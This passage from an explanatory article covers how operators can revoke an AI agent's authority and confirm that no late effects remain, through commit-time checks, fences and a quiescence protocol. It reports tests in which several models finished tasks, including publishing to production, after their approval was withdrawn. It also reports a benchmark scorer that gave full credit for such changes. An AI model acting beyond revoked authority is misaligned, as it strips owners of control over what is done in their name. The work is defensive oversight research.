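The acknowledgement therefore confirms only that the server received the request. The client doesn't have to check what happened next and may delete everything it stored about the task as soon as it requests cancellation. If it also deletes the task identifier, O may have no way to find out whether the export ran.

An Agent2Agent (A2A) server replies to a cancellation request with the task's updated state. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents a client library, the server tries to cancel the task but may fail because the task has already finished or because the server doesn't support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that cancellation requests also return a task in version 1. This is more informative than an empty reply, but O still depends on the server's report. The A2A specification describes the protocol as a way for "potentially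 opaque" systems to work together without access to each other's internal state.

In MCP, the status "cancelled" means that the request ended before completion. It does not show what the task had already done. An export could be marked "cancelled" after it had sent half the customer records.

### Effects that arrive after the stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six agent frameworks. Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation lead operators to expect that nothing more will happen once a run has stopped, although no framework formally promises this. The tests used small fixed workflows without a language model and recorded exactly when each effect occurred. None of the six fully met the expectation.

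Late effects often came from tools running in a separate thread. The framework stopped waiting for the tool and reported that the run was over, but the tool kept running until it finished. Some timeouts failed in the same way. One framework avoids the timeout fault by not allowing its built-in timeout on tools that it can't interrupt.

The message an agent receives can also be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect in all three trials. An agent that believed the report might run the command again.

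Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect must pass through. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate puts up a *fence*, a lasting barrier at the point of effect that blocks anything further from that run. SoundGate blocked every violation that Khan had measured and added about one millisecond to each write. It works only if tools have no other way to reach the outside world. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the built-in controls of several frameworks and protocols, found no fence at the point of effect in any of them. The checks they make before an effect all run inside the agent's own process.

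### Checking authority during use

An ordinary access check happens once, before access begins. In Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's *usage control* model, the system also checks authority while access continues. According to Zhu and Wang's summary, the decision can depend on continuing authorization, obligations the user must meet, conditions in the environment, and attributes that change with use, such as a remaining quota.

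Suppose W starts a 20-minute download at 11:50 and the storage service rechecks W's authority every minute. After O revokes M's grant at noon, the service cuts off the download by 12:01, provided the revocation has reached it. W keeps roughly the first half of the data. Usage control helps less with the queued job, because W is not using anything between 11:59 and 12:30. The service would need to check W's authority when the job starts.

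### Checking at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls such a check *commit-time authorization*. It takes place at the commit point, the last moment at which the service can still withhold the effect. The service must find at least one approval for which all of these hold:

- The grant is in force and covers exactly this effect.
- The facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of a file, still hold.
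- Any steps that had to come first have finished.
- The request matches the approved effect in its target, operation and content.
- The path by which the request arrived, such as a branch of the agent's work, is still open.

A single approval has to meet every condition. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version but then revokes it. A service that checked each condition separately could correctly find that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 matches the current version, and then accept work on version 8 even though no live approval covers it.

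The check and the effect must also form one indivisible step. If the service checked first and wrote afterwards, a revocation could arrive in between. PORTICO avoided this race by handling one request at a time. With an indivisible check at 12:30, the storage service would refuse W's export unless W's direct grant from O fully justified it on its own.

Stopping authorized work is harder when one service records approvals and another applies the effects. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact effect, and the other service uses up the reservation when it writes. If O's approval service issues a five-minute reservation at 11:59 and O revokes the authority at noon, the storage service may still accept the reservation until 12:04, or until 12:08 if each clock can be two minutes wrong. Ending the reservation at noon would require either that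 O can revoke it or that the services coordinate when the write happens.

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, each describing an action that the approval did not cover. In five, something had changed after the approval. OpenClaw, for example, ran an action already in its queue even though the owner had since tightened the policy.

### Whether agents notice the change

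An agent could in principle stop by itself once its authority ends. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an owner withdrew approval, or changed a fact it depended on, after the agent had begun. The prompt told the agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task without authority:

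| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's filters refused some of the runs.)

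The results without a signal were partly unavoidable, since the agent's tools could reveal the change in only 14 of the 36 cases. Use of the status tool is a better test of caution. GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. A notice helped every model, but Qwen failed in 12 of its 15 failed runs because it sent the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive.

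Measures of task success can hide the problem. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, four of the models made every change after the owner had revoked their authority, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full credit.

A check at the commit point doesn't depend on the agent's caution. In a coding test where permission was silently revoked, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to a production site in all 12 runs when the service checked only the state of the code. When the service checked authorization at commit time, none of the 12 attempts succeeded, and in 11 the agents published to a test site they had separate permission to use. The instructions had named the test site as an alternative, so the agents didn't have to discover it.

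### Retiring a root

Commit-time authorization determines whether one effect is allowed at one service. O may also want to know that no service anywhere can still act on M's grant. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for this and call its goal *root-scoped authorization quiescence*. "Quiescent" means at rest, and "root-scoped" means that the goal covers only authority that comes from one root.

The protocol retires everything issued under a root's current epoch. If O had a single root, retiring its epoch would also end W's direct grant. Suppose O therefore uses two keys as separate roots, key A for M's grant and key B for W's direct grant, and that A's epoch is 4. The 11:59 job carries A's epoch 4, and its message is still on its way to the queue at noon. The protocol then runs as follows:

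1. *Retire the epoch.* At 12:00, O's ledger advances A's epoch from 4 to 5. In the same transaction it fixes the list of providers that the shutdown must cover and the list of messages already sent under epoch 4, including the export job. Zhu and Wang call this transaction a *cut*.
2. *Forbid new grants.* From now on, the ledger refuses any new delegation under epoch 4, so M can't pass the right to another agent at 12:01. But the storage service may still accept work under epoch 4. It puts the export job in its queue at 12:01 and also allows W a small direct export of the March figures.
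3. *Install the fences.* Each provider verifies the cut and puts up a fence that survives restarts. The storage service does so at 12:02 and refuses every later request under epoch 4. It then issues a receipt for the March export, which it had accepted before the fence.
4. *Account for messages in transit.* Every message on the ledger's list must end in exactly one of three ways. A provider accepts it and takes responsibility for the resulting work, a fence rejects it, or it expires under a deadline that the provider enforces.
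5. *Move work with independent support.* If W has the direct grant, the provider can switch the queued job from A to B. It makes a new authorization decision, leaves the operation unchanged and records the switch in a single-use receipt.

When the job is due at 12:30, the fence rejects it unless the provider has moved it to B. The direct grant is not enough, because the job's record still names A. Without this step, a program could keep using M's authority while appearing to rely on its own.

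The system records every minimal set of roots that would be sufficient to authorize each job, and uses these sets to decide which jobs it can move. If either key can support a job, the sets are {A} and {B}, so the job can continue under B when A's epoch ends. If the policy requires both keys, the only set is {A, B}, and the job ends with A's epoch. The record can represent joint approval, which *VERA*'s rule for withdrawing a delegation leaves out.

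Messages need separate accounting because two providers can both be idle while work travels between them. One may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the other an empty incoming queue just before it receives it. Both reports are true, but the job still exists. The protocol therefore requires

messages recorded as sent = messages on the ledger's list = messages with a recorded end

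The comparison identifies each message instead of relying on a total, so an extra copy of one can't hide the loss of another. Older methods for detecting when a distributed computation has finished also account for messages in transit, but they check whether every process is idle. That doesn't establish whether work under A has stopped, because W may still be working under B, and a timer may be set to start an export even when every process is idle.

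### Three verdicts

Each provider signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its messages. A verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every provider on the list has a fence, every job and message has an acceptable end, and every effect accepted before a fence has a receipt.
- *Not quiescent*: the evidence shows something specific that is still open, such as an export job waiting in a queue without a fence.
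- *Indeterminate*: the evidence shows nothing open but is missing, out of date or contradictory, perhaps because a provider has not replied.

If one provider reports an open job and another doesn't reply, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one open job is enough to settle it. Neither waiting longer nor an agent's assurance that it has stopped can change either negative verdict to "quiescent". By contrast, a browser that accepted a certificate when it couldn't complete the revocation check was assuming, without evidence, that the certificate was still valid.

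An effect may still occur after a verdict of "quiescent", because the protocol counts an effect as accepted when the provider makes its last authorization check, even if the effect comes later. If the storage service checks each job again when it starts, the fence stops the 12:30 export. If it makes its last check when the job enters the queue, it accepted the export at 12:01, one minute before the fence. It can then issue a receipt, and the verifier can declare A's epoch 4 quiescent, but the data can still leave at 12:30. O therefore needs to know when each provider makes its last check before relying on the verdict.

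### Tests on a local ledger

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 gave the expected outcome. Seven of them show most directly what the fence adds. In each, a separate process had already scheduled an effect before the test intervened, and it presented the effect to the service afterwards:

| Intervention | Late effects accepted | Late effects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
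| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence, with a process that had opened the ledger before the cut | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

In the cancellation cases, Zhu and Wang programmed the process to acknowledge the cancellation and then present its effect anyway. These cases therefore show that an acknowledgement can't prevent a late effect, but they don't measure how often one occurs. Other cases covered an export-like job moved to a second root, a missing fence and a message still in transit. Of the 17 cases, six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The other six tested plain cancellation, repeated requests or invalid operations.

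A separately written program checked the records of all 17 cases and confirmed every outcome. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the changes left no obvious trace. The program detected all 44 alterations.

These tests all ran on a local ledger with no external provider. The effects were entries in a file, and names such as "MCP" and "OAuth" were only labels for types of provider. The tests show that the software follows its own rules in a few planned situations. They did not examine how a real queue or payment service behaves, or how often a company with many providers would reach "quiescent".

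### A complete list and cooperative providers

Zhu and Wang prove, under nine assumptions, that the protocol never wrongly announces "quiescent". Proving that it eventually finishes requires two more assumptions.

The hardest assumption to meet may be that the list of providers is complete. If O knows about a provider but can't inspect it, the verdict is "indeterminate" and O knows where to look. But the evidence won't reveal a provider that O has forgotten, so the verifier may return "quiescent" while an export is still pending there. After the theft of Drift's tokens, a shutdown that listed only Salesforce would have missed the tokens for Drift's email integration.

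The protocol also requires every delegation to pass through the root's ledger, so M could no longer delegate to W without telling anyone. Exchanged tokens are a likely gap, since they may have no link to the original tokens.

Each provider must also cooperate by putting a fence at the point of effect, finding all the work under the old epoch and issuing accurate receipts. The standard cancellation replies in MCP and A2A provide none of this, so each service would need an adapter. A signature on a report proves only who made it, so a provider that lies about its queue can still sign a false report of "quiescent".

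Better software on O's side can't compensate for a provider that reveals too little. Suppose a provider offers no fence, no deadline and no reliable way to ask about its work. O receives the same replies whether the provider has deleted the export job or still has it queued. A verifier that sees only those replies must give the same verdict in both cases, and "quiescent" would be wrong in one of them. An enforced deadline would help. If the provider discards every queued job after an hour, O can wait until the job must have expired, as long as the provider's clock is reliable and the job hasn't created further work elsewhere.

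The protocol is designed to put safety ahead of completion, so one provider that never replies can prevent the "quiescent" verdict forever. Meanwhile, O can cut that provider off from the others or treat the work there as still active.

### What has already happened

Neither a fence nor a certificate can take back the March figures that W exported at 12:01, an email that a recipient has read, or a payment that has reached another bank.

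A new action, such as a refund or a request to delete a file, can reverse some effects. Zhu and Wang treat such a reversal as separate work that needs its own authority. M may be best able to identify which exports to reverse, but after noon it is no longer authorized to access the data. O must give the job to someone else or issue M a new grant limited to the repair. The receipts help by identifying the effects that each provider accepted before its fence.
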